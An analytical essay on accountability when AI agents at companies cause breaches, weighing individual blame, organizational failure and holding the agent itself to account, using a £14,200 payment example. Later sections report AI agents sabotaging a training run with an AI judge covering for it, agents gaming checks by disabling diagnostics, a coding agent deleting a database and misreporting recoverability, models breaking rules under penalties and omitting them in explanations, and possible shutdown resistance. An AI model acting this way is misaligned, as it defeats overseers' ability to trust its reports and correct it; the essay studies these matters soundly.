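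The bank's term "digital employee" also fits poorly with the tool argument. Ferguson would presumably dislike it, and there is a practical reason to avoid it. Smith (2026), in *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame*, mentions an experiment in which people caught fewer errors when the AI system was presented as a named teammate.

### When an employer can discipline someone

In a global IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources, 43 per cent of the employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Lapointe, whose interview with Canadian HR Reporter began with this finding, warns against equating blame with unfair discipline. She considers AI an ordinary work tool and thinks employers should handle its misuse as they would the misuse of any other tool.

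The employer therefore needs a policy and must show that the employee was trained and knew the rules. It then has to consider whether the employee used judgement and checked the information. In Lapointe's example, an employee copies an AI tool's invented answer into a message to a client without reading it over, and causes serious damage. Discipline is appropriate there even if the company had approved the tool. The case is different if the employee followed the policy, double-checked and still made a mistake. Lapointe advises against rules that make suspension or dismissal automatic for a particular mistake, and she expects the employer to investigate as it would in any other case.

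Under the Acas code, employers should also act consistently. A company that praised its finance team all year for clearing invoices quickly, knowing that nobody checked them, cannot fairly dismiss the first clerk whose unchecked invoice turns out to be bad.

To hold a clerk answerable for supervising the payments agent, the employer might rely on a rule that the clerk must read the list of exceptions before the four o'clock payment run. The employer would need evidence that someone had taught the clerk to read the list and that the clerk knew whose job it was. An instruction to "use AI responsibly" would not be enough, because it does not tell the clerk what to do before the payment run.

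There are few actual cases, and they are not close to this one. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes a company that fired a developer after they deployed AI-generated code that brought down its live system. The company had strongly encouraged staff to use AI coding tools. The dismissal looks hard to defend by Lapointe's criteria, unless the developer had also ignored a rule about testing. But the entry is an AI-generated summary that does not name the company and leaves unclear whether an agent was involved.

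Simmons & Simmons' *Employment Law Alert UK* (2026) describes a better-documented failure, at the law firm Pinsent Masons, that came before the English High Court. A junior solicitor used AI to draft two letters to the court, and the letters quoted a provision that does not exist in the insolvency rules. The supervising solicitors did not check it. The court held that all the solicitors involved had a duty to ensure that what they submitted was accurate, and the judge called the failure to check the text of the rule "inexcusable". The ruling seems fair to all of them, because any of them could have looked up the rule in minutes and a person still had to send the letters.

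Australia's Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal of a senior developer at a Fujifilm subsidiary, according to ACS's *Software developer loses case after using AI*. The Commission found that he had become "ungovernable", partly because he relied on AI to write messages to colleagues, which it described as "dense, repetitive and often rambling". Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Fujifilm Data Management Solutions Pty Ltd* (2026) covers what appears to be the same dispute and reports that a Full Bench refused him permission to appeal. That case was about the developer's own conduct, and the Pinsent Masons case was about text that people chose to send, so neither establishes whether an employer can dismiss a supervisor for something an agent did unprompted.

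### Open-source projects and the missing contributor

Open-source software projects have had to face this question in public, and most of those in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* make "the contributor" responsible. LLVM, a compiler project, has a demanding version of the rule. Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote for them before asking anyone else to look at it, and must be able to answer reviewers' questions without going back to the model. A company could ask the same of an agent's supervisor, because someone who can explain the agent's work without asking the agent has probably supervised it.

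The rule works only if there is a person to question. After an agent submitted code to SymPy without anyone's approval, someone pointed out on the project's mailing list that "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". LLVM and matplotlib avoid the problem by prohibiting such submissions.

A company can end up in SymPy's position if an agent keeps running after the employee who set it up has left. Unlike a volunteer project, the company issues the agent's credentials, so it can make them expire when the agent's owner leaves.

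### The moral crumple zone

The person closest to an agent may have had very little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it.

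Her best-known aviation case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning cut out at very low speeds because the computers treated the readings as invalid. It came back when the nose dropped, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

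Elish argues that automation had left the pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment, though she does not deny that they made mistakes. In earlier work on the history of aviation, Elish and Tim Hwang found that responsibility for accidents stayed with the pilot even as autopilots took over more of the flying.

She makes a similar argument about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators thought the open valve was shut and reduced the flow of cooling water to the reactor.

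How far this applies to an agent depends on which person would answer for it. Suppose a clerk told the payments agent to clear the overdue invoices by Friday. Months earlier, an engineer had connected the agent to the bank and given it permission to pay any amount. The finance manager had taken over the team and its agent six weeks before the £14,200 payment went out.

The clerk is the person most likely to become a crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over, because the log puts their request right next to the payment. But the clerk was entitled to make the request, did not know that the agent had no access to the warehouse's records, and never saw the payment before it went out. The case for making the clerk answer would be stronger if the agent had displayed the amount and the missing approval, and the clerk had clicked "confirm" without looking.

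The engineer rarely fits Elish's description. This engineer had weeks before the launch, rather than four minutes in an emergency, to cap the agent's payments at £10,000, and should answer for not doing so unless the finance department failed to mention the limit or insisted on full access despite a warning. But the engineer made that decision long before the payment, so an investigation that starts with whoever was nearest the payment may never reach it. The claim that the supervisor or user is closest to the facts fails here because the clerk knows most about the task, while the fact that matters is a permission setting.

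The manager's responsibility for the agent grows with time. In the first week, the manager may have had only a handover note naming the agent, and blame would be unfair. By the sixth week, the manager has had a reasonable chance to ask what the agent can do and to have its access reduced. If the manager asked and the IT department never replied, most of the blame should shift to the IT department.

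### When blame is fair

Defenders of individual blame can accept all this and reply that most supervisors are not in the position of those pilots. They say blame is fair when a person's authority, information and time to act were real. Trent sets a similar standard for humans who approve an agent's actions, writing that oversight needs time, context, competence and "the actual ability to say no", and that a button people press by habit does not count. The two sides therefore largely agree on the principle and mostly disagree about how often workplaces meet it.

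An employer can turn the principle into a test. It should find the last point at which the person could have prevented the breach, and then ask:

1. Could they have stopped or restricted the agent without anyone else's permission, and without getting into trouble for the delay?
2. Did they have the fact that showed a breach was likely, or could they easily have got it?
3. Given the rest of their work, did they have long enough to notice the problem and act?

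If the answer to each is yes, it is fair to make the person answer, and to discipline them if Lapointe's conditions are also met. If any answer is no, the employer should put the same questions to whoever controlled what was missing, because otherwise the test could excuse everyone. Suppose a company makes one employee review 400 of an agent's payments in an eight-hour day. That allows 72 seconds per payment with no breaks, so the employee did not have enough time. But the manager who set the number knew what it was, could have lowered it, and had months to do so.

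Lapointe's conditions alone would not protect that employee. The company may have a clear policy that a person must review every payment, and a signed form proving that it trained the employee to do so. These show that the employee knew what to do, but not that anyone could have done it in 72 seconds. A strict policy can even create a crumple zone, because whenever the agent makes a payment that breaks the rules, the person who had to review it will have broken a rule too.

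Authority is the hardest of the conditions to judge, because a supervisor may have a stop button and still be afraid to use it. In the IBM survey, 41 per cent of the heads of human resources believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding an AI system's output. Where the head of human resources shared responsibility for choosing which decisions stay with people, 76 per cent of employees felt safe doing so, against 43 per cent where human resources only advised. The survey does not show that this role caused the difference, because companies that give human resources a say may be easier places to object. An investigator can get better evidence by asking when someone in the supervisor's job last stopped the agent, and what their manager said afterwards.

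## The case for treating a breach as the organization's failure

Sometimes no one person in an organization has the authority, the information and the time to prevent a breach. In the case of the £14,200 invoice, warehouse staff knew they had rejected the goods, the engineer controlled the agent's permissions, and the clerk knew the agent was about to clear the queue. People who want the organization as a whole to answer start from breaches like this one. They think the company should ask how its arrangement of the work allowed the payment to go out even though each person could act sensibly, and then change that arrangement. Most of the support for this view comes from studies of government failures and industrial disasters, and some of it applies to agents much better than the rest.

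### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article on government decisions to which many officials contribute. He thought that blaming the whole group distorts the idea of responsibility, as does automatically blaming whoever is at the top. Rather than have the organization answer in the officials' place, he preferred to ask whether each official had helped to cause the outcome, and had done so freely and knowingly.

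In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he accepts that organizations can reasonably pay fines and damages but objects to holding only the organization responsible, because individuals still suffer many of the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. And if nobody separates their contributions, careful and careless engineers are judged equally guilty or equally innocent. He adds that investigators often fail to find responsible people because they describe the outcome too broadly. After an oil spill, for example, they could identify the people who skipped particular precautions, even though no one person caused the whole spill.

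Even so, Thompson concedes that an investigator can add up everyone's share of the blame and still fall well short of accounting for the harm. Braham and van Hees (2009) are more optimistic, arguing in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that others have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility disappears when people act as a group. Elsewhere they distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it.

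Responsibility for the invoice seems fragmented, with the engineer responsible for the unlimited permission and whoever wrote the handover note responsible for what it left out. A company also has fewer people to consider than a government, perhaps eight, and most of them are named in its change records. The problem of many hands is therefore a good reason for a company to look beyond the first name it finds, but not to name nobody.

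### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that some accidents happen without anyone having done anything seriously wrong. He developed the theory from the Three Mile Island accident. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed at the plant, three of which had failed before. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but they couldn't handle all four together, even though they followed their training.

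Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties of a system:

- Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another has more of it than an assembly line.
- Tight coupling means that there is little slack. Steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with few substitutes, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

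Perrow calls accidents "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that accidents are built into the system, though they may be very rare. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can usually see why one fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can cover for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Agents can give an office both properties. Suppose one agent merges duplicate supplier records and another pays invoices. The first merges two records and keeps an old "pre-approved" mark from one of them. The second reads the mark and pays within seconds. Each agent did what its own team had tested, but no team had tested the two together. The mistake may also be impossible to reverse. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that agents now delete databases and generate legal documents, and that nobody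 can simply take back a wrong output.

Most breaches by agents are probably what Perrow calls component failures, which are far more common than system accidents and which people could have prevented. He excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger from his theory of normal accidents because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Giving an agent no payment cap is the same kind of mistake, and a company that called the £14,200 payment a normal accident would be excusing itself.

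A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level can make risky systems dependable. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found Perrow's the better guide. He also argued that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. That concern also applies when a company adds a second agent to check the first.

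Perrow's remedy, looser coupling, applies to more cases than his diagnosis does. If the bank holds an agent's payments until the next morning, warehouse staff have a night to object. The company pays its suppliers a day later, which costs very little for most invoices.

### Challenger and the slow acceptance of risk

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, set out to study the Challenger disaster as a case of wrongdoing and changed her mind. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster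 Became a Case Study*, the official report led Vaughan to expect "amoral, calculating managers" who had broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

She read 160 interviews from the official inquiry and 122,000 pages of NASA material, and did interviews of her own. She picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules in each. In one example from *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, the commissioners thought that managers had recklessly "waived" safety requirements, but a waiver was a formal NASA procedure with its own steps.

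Vaughan found instead that the standard for what counted as safe had changed gradually. Engineers inspected the boosters after each flight, found damage to the seals, analysed it and made repairs. Because the shuttle kept coming back, they and their managers came to accept some damage, and later more. They compared new damage with what they had accepted before, and hardly anyone noticed how far the standard had moved since the first flights. She called this the normalization of deviance.

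Two other conditions contributed to it. Compromises between cost, schedule and safety were a normal part of the job, and reports lost detail as they went up the hierarchy. By the night of the call, the engineers' case against launching relied on data they had previously used to support launches. NASA's staff noticed this, and also pointed out that gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. Vaughan worked on the investigation, and its findings were similar to those about Challenger. Few of the senior administrators from the time of Challenger were still in their posts by 1996, so the same kind of failure happened again under different leaders, which supports her argument. It also shows how an organization can lose a lesson when the people who learned it leave.

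Vaughan's work applies to agents better than Perrow's because it is about how people treat exceptions, which doesn't depend on exotic technology. Suppose the month-end check finds two unapproved payments above £10,000 in the agent's first month. Both are for genuine bills, so the finance manager approves them afterwards. The next month there are three. By the fifth month nobody thinks of these payments as breaches, though no one has decided to drop the rule.

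The two settings differ in ways that partly offset each other. NASA's engineers could not inspect the seals during a flight, whereas a company can watch every payment as it happens. But a shuttle flew only a few times a year, while an agent may produce dozens of small exceptions a week, so people have far more chances to get used to ignoring them.

Vaughan's explanation is also only one of several. Davies, in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, recalls four accounts of Challenger set out by Bovens and Paul 't Hart. The first is that people at Thiokol disregarded warnings about the seals. The second is that Thiokol and NASA communicated badly. The third is that NASA had stopped putting safety first and launched unless somebody could show a specific danger. The fourth is that American space policy had left NASA competing for money and anxious to keep up its launches. All four can be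 true at once. As Davies notes, an investigator who wants to find a particular party responsible can choose the level of analysis accordingly. An investigator could hold the organization responsible this way, as well as a clerk.

### Blameless review and just culture

Software companies have turned some of this thinking into a routine. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter by the engineers who keep its services running, describes a written review that follows any serious incident. Each team decides in advance what triggers a review, and the triggers include any loss of data or failure of monitoring. The reviewers record what happened, its effects, its causes and how to prevent a recurrence, and senior engineers check whether the analysis went deep enough. Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, mainly because people who expect punishment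 may hide what they know. Google credits these reviews with reducing its outages but gives no figures.

In an older example from aviation, a controller at Los Angeles airport cleared a jet in February 1991 to land on a runway where a commuter plane was waiting, and 35 people died. She went back to the tower, told her supervisor which plane she thought the jet had hit, and later gave investigators a full account. Nobody punished her. According to 250bpm's *Accountability sinks*, an essay by a former Google engineer, the investigation described controllers coping with broken radar, poor visibility and distracting extra duties. Dismissing her would not have fixed any of those problems. The case is weaker evidence that leniency makes people candid, because she spoke up before she could know how the authorities would treat her.

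An agent needs no such protection, since fear will not make it alter its log. But a company that examines only the log will miss what people could tell it. The engineer may be the only person who knows that finance never mentioned the £10,000 limit, and only the former finance manager knows why the exceptions stopped seeming important.

The assumption that everyone meant well is sometimes false, and "just culture" tries to allow for that. Geraghty's *Just Culture* traces the idea to the psychologist James Reason's 1997 book on organizational accidents. David Marx later extended the idea to healthcare. In AHRQ PSNet's *Conversation with David Marx, JD*, he distinguishes inadvertent error, such as drifting over the speed limit; at-risk behaviour, such as skipping a patient identity check because time is short; and recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk.

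The American hospital group UMMS (2020) gives its managers a decision tree, adapted partly from Reason's work, that sets a response for each kind of conduct. The manager consoles a person who made an error, coaches one who took a risky shortcut, and considers corrective action against one who was reckless. In every case, the manager must also look for a failure in the system.

The same categories apply to the people around an agent. An engineer who types a limit of £100,000 instead of £10,000 has made an error. A reviewer who approves payments in batches because the queue is long has fallen into a risky habit. An executive who knows that the payment block is broken and orders the launch anyway to meet a deadline has been reckless, and a blameless review should not protect them.

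Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks the categories look more objective than they are. In *Just culture* (2009) he argues that culpability is not inherent in an act, and that what matters most is who gets to draw the line. In a checklist, Dekker (2024) describes a retributive approach, which is to ask which rule someone broke, how bad the breach was and what the consequences should be. He prefers to ask who suffered harm, what they need, and who has an obligation to meet that need.

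Dekker has a point about companies. If the executive who sponsored the agent decides whether the batch approvals were a habit or recklessness, the reviewer has reason to worry. Someone outside the chain of command should decide. But Dekker's argument doesn't remove the need for the decision, because an employer still has to treat the executive who ignored the broken block differently from the engineer who mistyped a number. Announcing a just culture isn't enough either. The patient-safety organization ECRI reports in *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* that hospital leaders often define the terms correctly while their disciplinary policies contradict them.

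### A review of the £14,200 payment

Investigators looking for a culprit might trace the breach past the clerk to the engineer who set no cap on payments. They might then stop, because the missing cap explains how the money left the bank.

The equivalent mistake with software is to stop at "the agent misread the instruction". Perrow observes that investigators like to blame operators because the remedy is then a new or better-trained operator, and the company can leave everything else alone. Replacing the model is attractive for the same reason. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) suggests asking, as Google's engineers do, whether the next person would have made the same mistake, and why the system let them. With an agent, reviewers can partly test this by running the agent on the same task many times in a copy of the payment system, and checking whether another model,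 or the same model with access to the warehouse's records, also pays.

Suppose a different model pays the invoice just as often, and access to the records nearly always stops it. The reviewers then interview the staff and go back through five months of checks. They might produce a list like this:

| What the reviewers find | What has to change | Who must change it |
|---|---|---|
| The £10,000 limit was in the staff handbook but not in the engineer's specification | The payment system blocks larger payments that lack a second approval | Head of payment systems |
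| Someone had asked for a connection to the warehouse's records, but nobody owned the request | The agent can read rejections; until then, it holds any invoice without a confirmed delivery | Warehouse systems manager |
| Earlier checks found 14 unapproved payments, and the former finance manager approved them all afterwards | Each exception goes to someone outside the finance team the next morning | Financial controller |
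| The finance team's target counted only overdue invoices | The target also counts payments made in error | Finance director |

A search for a culprit would probably have found only what is in the first row. The third row may matter most. Fourteen times, the company had evidence that the agent could exceed its limit, and each time the bill was genuine and the problem seemed to be over. Disciplining the engineer would not have changed the habit of treating these cases as over, or the target that encouraged it.

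It also helps reviewers to compare the breach with months when nothing went wrong. Perrow complains that accident investigators blame whatever conditions they find and never visit the plants where the same conditions did no harm. The company can examine thousands of payments that went out correctly under the same permissions. If the finance team was under just as much pressure in those months, pressure alone cannot explain the breach.

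### Managers who outrun their mistakes

The sociologist Robert Jackall found good reasons to doubt this account's assumption that managers want to find the causes. In *Moral Mazes Redux*, Jackall (2009) recalls studying upper-middle managers at several American corporations in the 1980s, mainly a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm. Few of these bureaucracies had any formal way of tracking who was to blame for a mistake. Rising managers could move to a new post before the consequences appeared, leave others to take the blame, and with luck gain the authority to assign it. In an interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006), he attributed much of a manager's fate to being in the right or wrong place when something happened.

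Superiors also avoided knowing too much. *Moral mazes* (Jackall, 1988) describes bosses who kept sending a subordinate away to think again until the subordinate had worked out the details of the solution the boss already wanted. The boss got the result without what Jackall calls "guilty knowledge" of how it came about. Jackall also records a "circle of blame" after one process failed at a cost of nearly $50 million. The researchers faulted how the engineers had put the idea into practice, and the engineers faulted the research.

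Agents suit such managers because an executive can tell a team to have the agent halve the backlog and never learn which checks it skips to do so. The savings show up in the first quarter, while the executive is still there to take the credit, but the breach may come a year later. The supplier, the IT department and the finance team can each blame the others, and a review that names no one could then be what the executive wants.

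Jackall's fieldwork is old, and it describes how managers behaved at a few companies without measuring how common the behaviour was. Companies now keep electronic records of who approved and changed what. Those records would have made some of Jackall's managers easier to catch, but they capture the permissions an engineer set far more reliably than an executive's remark that the launch could not be delayed again. More record-keeping could therefore push blame further down the hierarchy.

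### Accountability sinks

In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, defines an accountability sink as a mechanism that produces decisions with no identifiable human owner. This can happen even when nobody is scheming. Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine*, as quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, adds that a sink must also keep the affected person's feedback from changing how the system works.

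One of Davies's examples, which 250bpm quotes, is from 1999, when 440 ground squirrels arrived at Schiphol airport without import papers. Airport staff put them all through an industrial shredder on the orders of a Dutch government department. The airline KLM later called this an "assessment mistake" by its employees. Davies observes that the only safeguard had been a vague hope that staff would disobey an order if it was grotesque enough. A company has much the same safeguard if it gives an agent a bad rule and relies on the agent, or on a hurried reviewer, to refuse in extreme cases.

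The insurer's claims agent could also become a sink. If it wrongly refuses a vulnerable customer and a second agent answers the complaint by restating the policy, the customer cannot reach anyone who could change the rule. Davies thinks some sinks are acceptable. He began his book intending to condemn managers who hide behind systems, but concluded that an industrial society cannot run if individuals have to make every decision themselves. For instance, people want a judge to apply the written law rather than a private opinion.

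A blameless review deliberately limits accountability, and 250bpm defends that limit as useful. The review becomes a harmful accountability sink when the company announces that "the process failed" and changes nothing. Davies's condition distinguishes the two cases by whether the feedback got through. Here, it got through if the warehouse manager's complaint about the lost money reached someone who could change the agent, and that person changed it.

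### A named person who has to fix it

Defenders of blameless review reply that it never ruled out naming who is responsible for repairs. Lunney and colleagues want every fix to have an owner, and say that omitting one is the surest way to leave the fix undone. They also want each fix to be specific enough that everyone can tell when it is done, so "block agent payments above £10,000 without a second approval" would pass but "improve oversight of the agent" would not. At Google, vice-presidents and directors regularly check whether the work is getting done. Even there, the most common shortcoming was a lack of follow-up, and unfinished urgent fixes had been open almost as long as trivial ones. A review without consequences for the people who broke something can work only if somebody has to answer for the repair.

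Thompson proposes a similar arrangement, but he starts with individuals. He wants investigators to find out what particular people did, mainly to separate individual mistakes from structural defects. The organization then appoints overseers to monitor the structure and correct it. If they neglect that job and the structure fails again, it is clear whom to blame. He criticizes the commission on the September 2001 attacks for declining to judge individuals. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, which left reformers unsure whose job to redesign. A blameless review of an agent's breach should therefore still record that the former finance manager approved the 14 exceptions, and why that seemed reasonable.

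The owner of a repair needs the budget to make it, or they will only become the next moral crumple zone. For this reason, Lunney and colleagues warn against assigning work to another team without its agreement. Whoever oversees agents should not also be in charge of promoting their use within the company. Thompson recounts that before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, one American agency had to both encourage offshore drilling and regulate its safety, and encouraging drilling tended to take priority. A senior executive should not be able to end the inquiry by publicly "taking responsibility". Thompson notes that in politics this gesture usually does the leader little harm and often ends the inquiry early.

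This reply answers most of what Jackall and Davies describe, since responsibility for a named repair is harder to escape than responsibility for a vague failure, and people with a complaint know where to take it. Its weakness is that nobody seems to have to answer for the first breach. That is tolerable for a £14,200 payment and much less so for a deleted customer database. Thompson's treatment of ignorance addresses part of this problem. He argues that an executive need not have foreseen the particular act, because some patterns of fault are common enough that any competent official should guard against them. Giving a payments agent unlimited access to the bank is by now a fault of that kind, and whoever approved it should have to answer for the first breach. When a breach arises from two agents interacting in a way nobody had seen before, it is fairer to hold someone to account only from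 the repair onward.

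## The case for holding the agent itself to account

Some people want the agent itself to face the consequences of a breach, which can mean three different things. The agent could have its own identity, permissions and record, much as an employee has a login and a personnel file. The company could correct the agent by suspending it, narrowing its access or retraining the model. Or the agent could be answerable as a person is, which means it would have to justify what it did and would have a reason to behave because it could be penalized. The case for identity is strong and the case for correction is good within limits, but answerability depends on conditions that companies cannot meet today.

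### Treating the model as an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that companies should treat advanced models like insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to important systems. He reasons that any capable actor with such access, even one without malice, can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, and that companies have spent decades learning to limit the damage when an employee does. They establish who each person is, grant only the access the job needs and log what people do.

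Nadella wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, where it cannot alter them. He thinks models need this more than older software did. When a traditional program went wrong, engineers could trace the fault to particular code, but nobody can yet trace a model's output to particular training data. An authorized person should be able to pause or shut down the model in the middle of a task. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's own account.

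The £14,200 invoice shows why a separate identity helps. If the payments agent uses the clerk's login, the bank's records show that the clerk paid. If the agent has its own login, the company can see which of them paid, cap the agent's payments, and cut it off without locking the clerk out. Nadella had already said in June that agents need identities, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *You need to give them identities*. The consultant Mark Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares the idea with a delegations register, a company's list of who may sign for what. An analyst does not get signing rights over the treasury account just for being brilliant, but Neely thinks most companies decide both what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do with a single click.

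None of this makes the agent itself accountable. Nadella himself writes that companies cannot outsource responsibility for what models do on their behalf. Ang (2026), in *The accountability is with Mike*, reports a similar rule from Mike Cannon-Brookes, chief executive of the software company Atlassian, who wants a named person to remain accountable for an agent.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this kind of tracing "thin" identity. It links each action to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. They imagine a man whose AI assistant offers to speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorized the connection.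 A company can avoid most of this by refusing credentials to any agent without a named owner, including agents started by other agents.

### What restrains the agent beforehand

Controls on human insiders work partly because an insider who abuses access may lose a job or go to prison. An agent faces no such pressure. DeBardeleben calls this gap accountability asymmetry. In his example, an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off the diagnostic that shows the physics going wrong. A scientist tempted to do either would know beforehand that it could damage their career. If the laboratory later pays for an agent's error, that comes too late to influence the agent's choice. DeBardeleben treats "who pays after failure" as a separate question from what stops the action going through.

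DeBardeleben also raises the obvious objection that nobody holds an autopilot or a medical device to account, because regulating the people who make and use them is enough. He accepts most of this and does not want to shift blame onto the model, but he wants the limits a firm sets in advance to match what the agent can do. An assistant that only reads logs needs few limits, but one that can change a simulation and submit it needs narrow permissions, a safe place to test changes, a way to undo them, and approval from something other than the process that proposed them.

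His argument therefore supports caps and blocks much more than it supports punishing agents. It is also a useful warning to anyone who wants the organization as a whole to answer, because a board can accept responsibility for the payments agent without stopping any of its payments.

A second model is not always an independent check, either. DeBardeleben describes simulated cases in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge read the record but declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

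Engineers can build substitutes for several of the things discipline does, though each leaves something out.

| Purpose of discipline | Nearest technical substitute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what happened | A tamper-proof log, and reruns of the task with one fact changed | Somebody who can justify the choice |
| Deterring a breach | A block that makes the action impossible | Protection against breaches nobody thought to block |
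| Correcting the fault | New instructions, better data or another version of the model | Somebody who notices the fault and has the authority to fix it |
| Removing the wrongdoer | Revoked credentials | A remedy for other copies with the same fault |
| Warning others | A notice in the records that other agents read | Much effect on agents that copy what they see, or on human colleagues |
| Satisfying whoever suffered | None; a refund comes from the company | A person who faces consequences |

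Retraining is a limited option for most companies because a supplier usually owns the model. The company can instead change the instructions and tools around the model, or switch to another one, and then has to check that the change worked.

### Whether a penalty deters a model

There is a serious argument that threats could work. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents pursue goals and already adapt to obstacles and costs. For example, an agent whose hardware is too slow may move the work to the cloud. A penalty would be one more thing to adapt to. If a breach would set back the agent's goal, and the agent knows it, a competent agent should avoid the breach, whether or not it is conscious.

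Experiments on penalties give mixed support. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the researchers stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

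The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, both Google models. Five models still complied every time. The fine was no larger than the saving, so with an audit unlikely, breaking the rule cost less on average. A larger fine and a likely audit brought Gemini back to 100%. The researchers compare this with a study in which more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

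News of another company's fine worked better for some models. When the researchers used milder wording and mentioned such a fine, compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8% to 92%, but GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, hardly responded. Adding a deadline to the same mild wording and small fine cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. A supplier demanding payment could put similar pressure on a payments agent.

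Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences between models mean little, but these changes are far too large to dismiss. The more important limitation is that the fine fell on the company, so the experiment tested how an agent weighs its employer's penalties, not whether it can fear for itself.

The threat of shutdown could deter an agent only if it had some stake in its own future. DeBardeleben warns that such an agent might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. Arbel and colleagues also recognize the danger, since an agent that has been switched off cannot finish any task. An agent that the threat could deter would also have a reason to interfere with Nadella's emergency brake. An employer that can block a payment above £10,000 has no good reason to take that risk.

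### Which copy to dismiss

Suppose thirty copies of the payments agent are clearing invoices, and one of them pays the £14,200. The company can revoke that copy's credentials, but the other twenty-nine have the same model, instructions and permissions, so each may still make the same payment.

Arbel and colleagues explain the difficulty with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty has done so that Betty can carry on. A penalty therefore has to reach whatever holds the goal, which for an agent could be the model, one running copy or a group of copies. Arbel and colleagues call the task of drawing these boundaries "thick" identity.

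Correction is easier, because the company only has to find the fault. If the fault is a missing payment cap, every copy needs the cap. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the language model, which only returns text and suggested actions, from the software around it, which controls whether those actions are carried out. A company that replaces the model but leaves that software alone may not fix the fault.

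### An agent's account of itself

In a disciplinary hearing, an employee's account carries weight partly because lying could make things worse for the employee, a risk that an agent does not face. Arbel and colleagues cite some research in which models described their own goals reliably, but also a coding agent that deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes and then wrongly stated that nobody could recover the data.

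Okamoto and colleagues classified what the models wrote in 6,743 cases where they had picked an uncertified supplier. In 96% of cases the model mentioned the regulation, so a reader would have known there was a problem. In the other 4% it recommended the supplier on price, quality or delivery alone. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 left out the regulation most often, although both were among the four most compliant models. A company that picks an agent because it rarely breaks rules could therefore find its few breaches unusually hard to spot.

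Even an agent that mentions the rule in its reply may not give the real reason it broke it. Nadella insists that models show their reasoning, but he does not think anyone can depend on that reasoning yet.

### Answering as a person does

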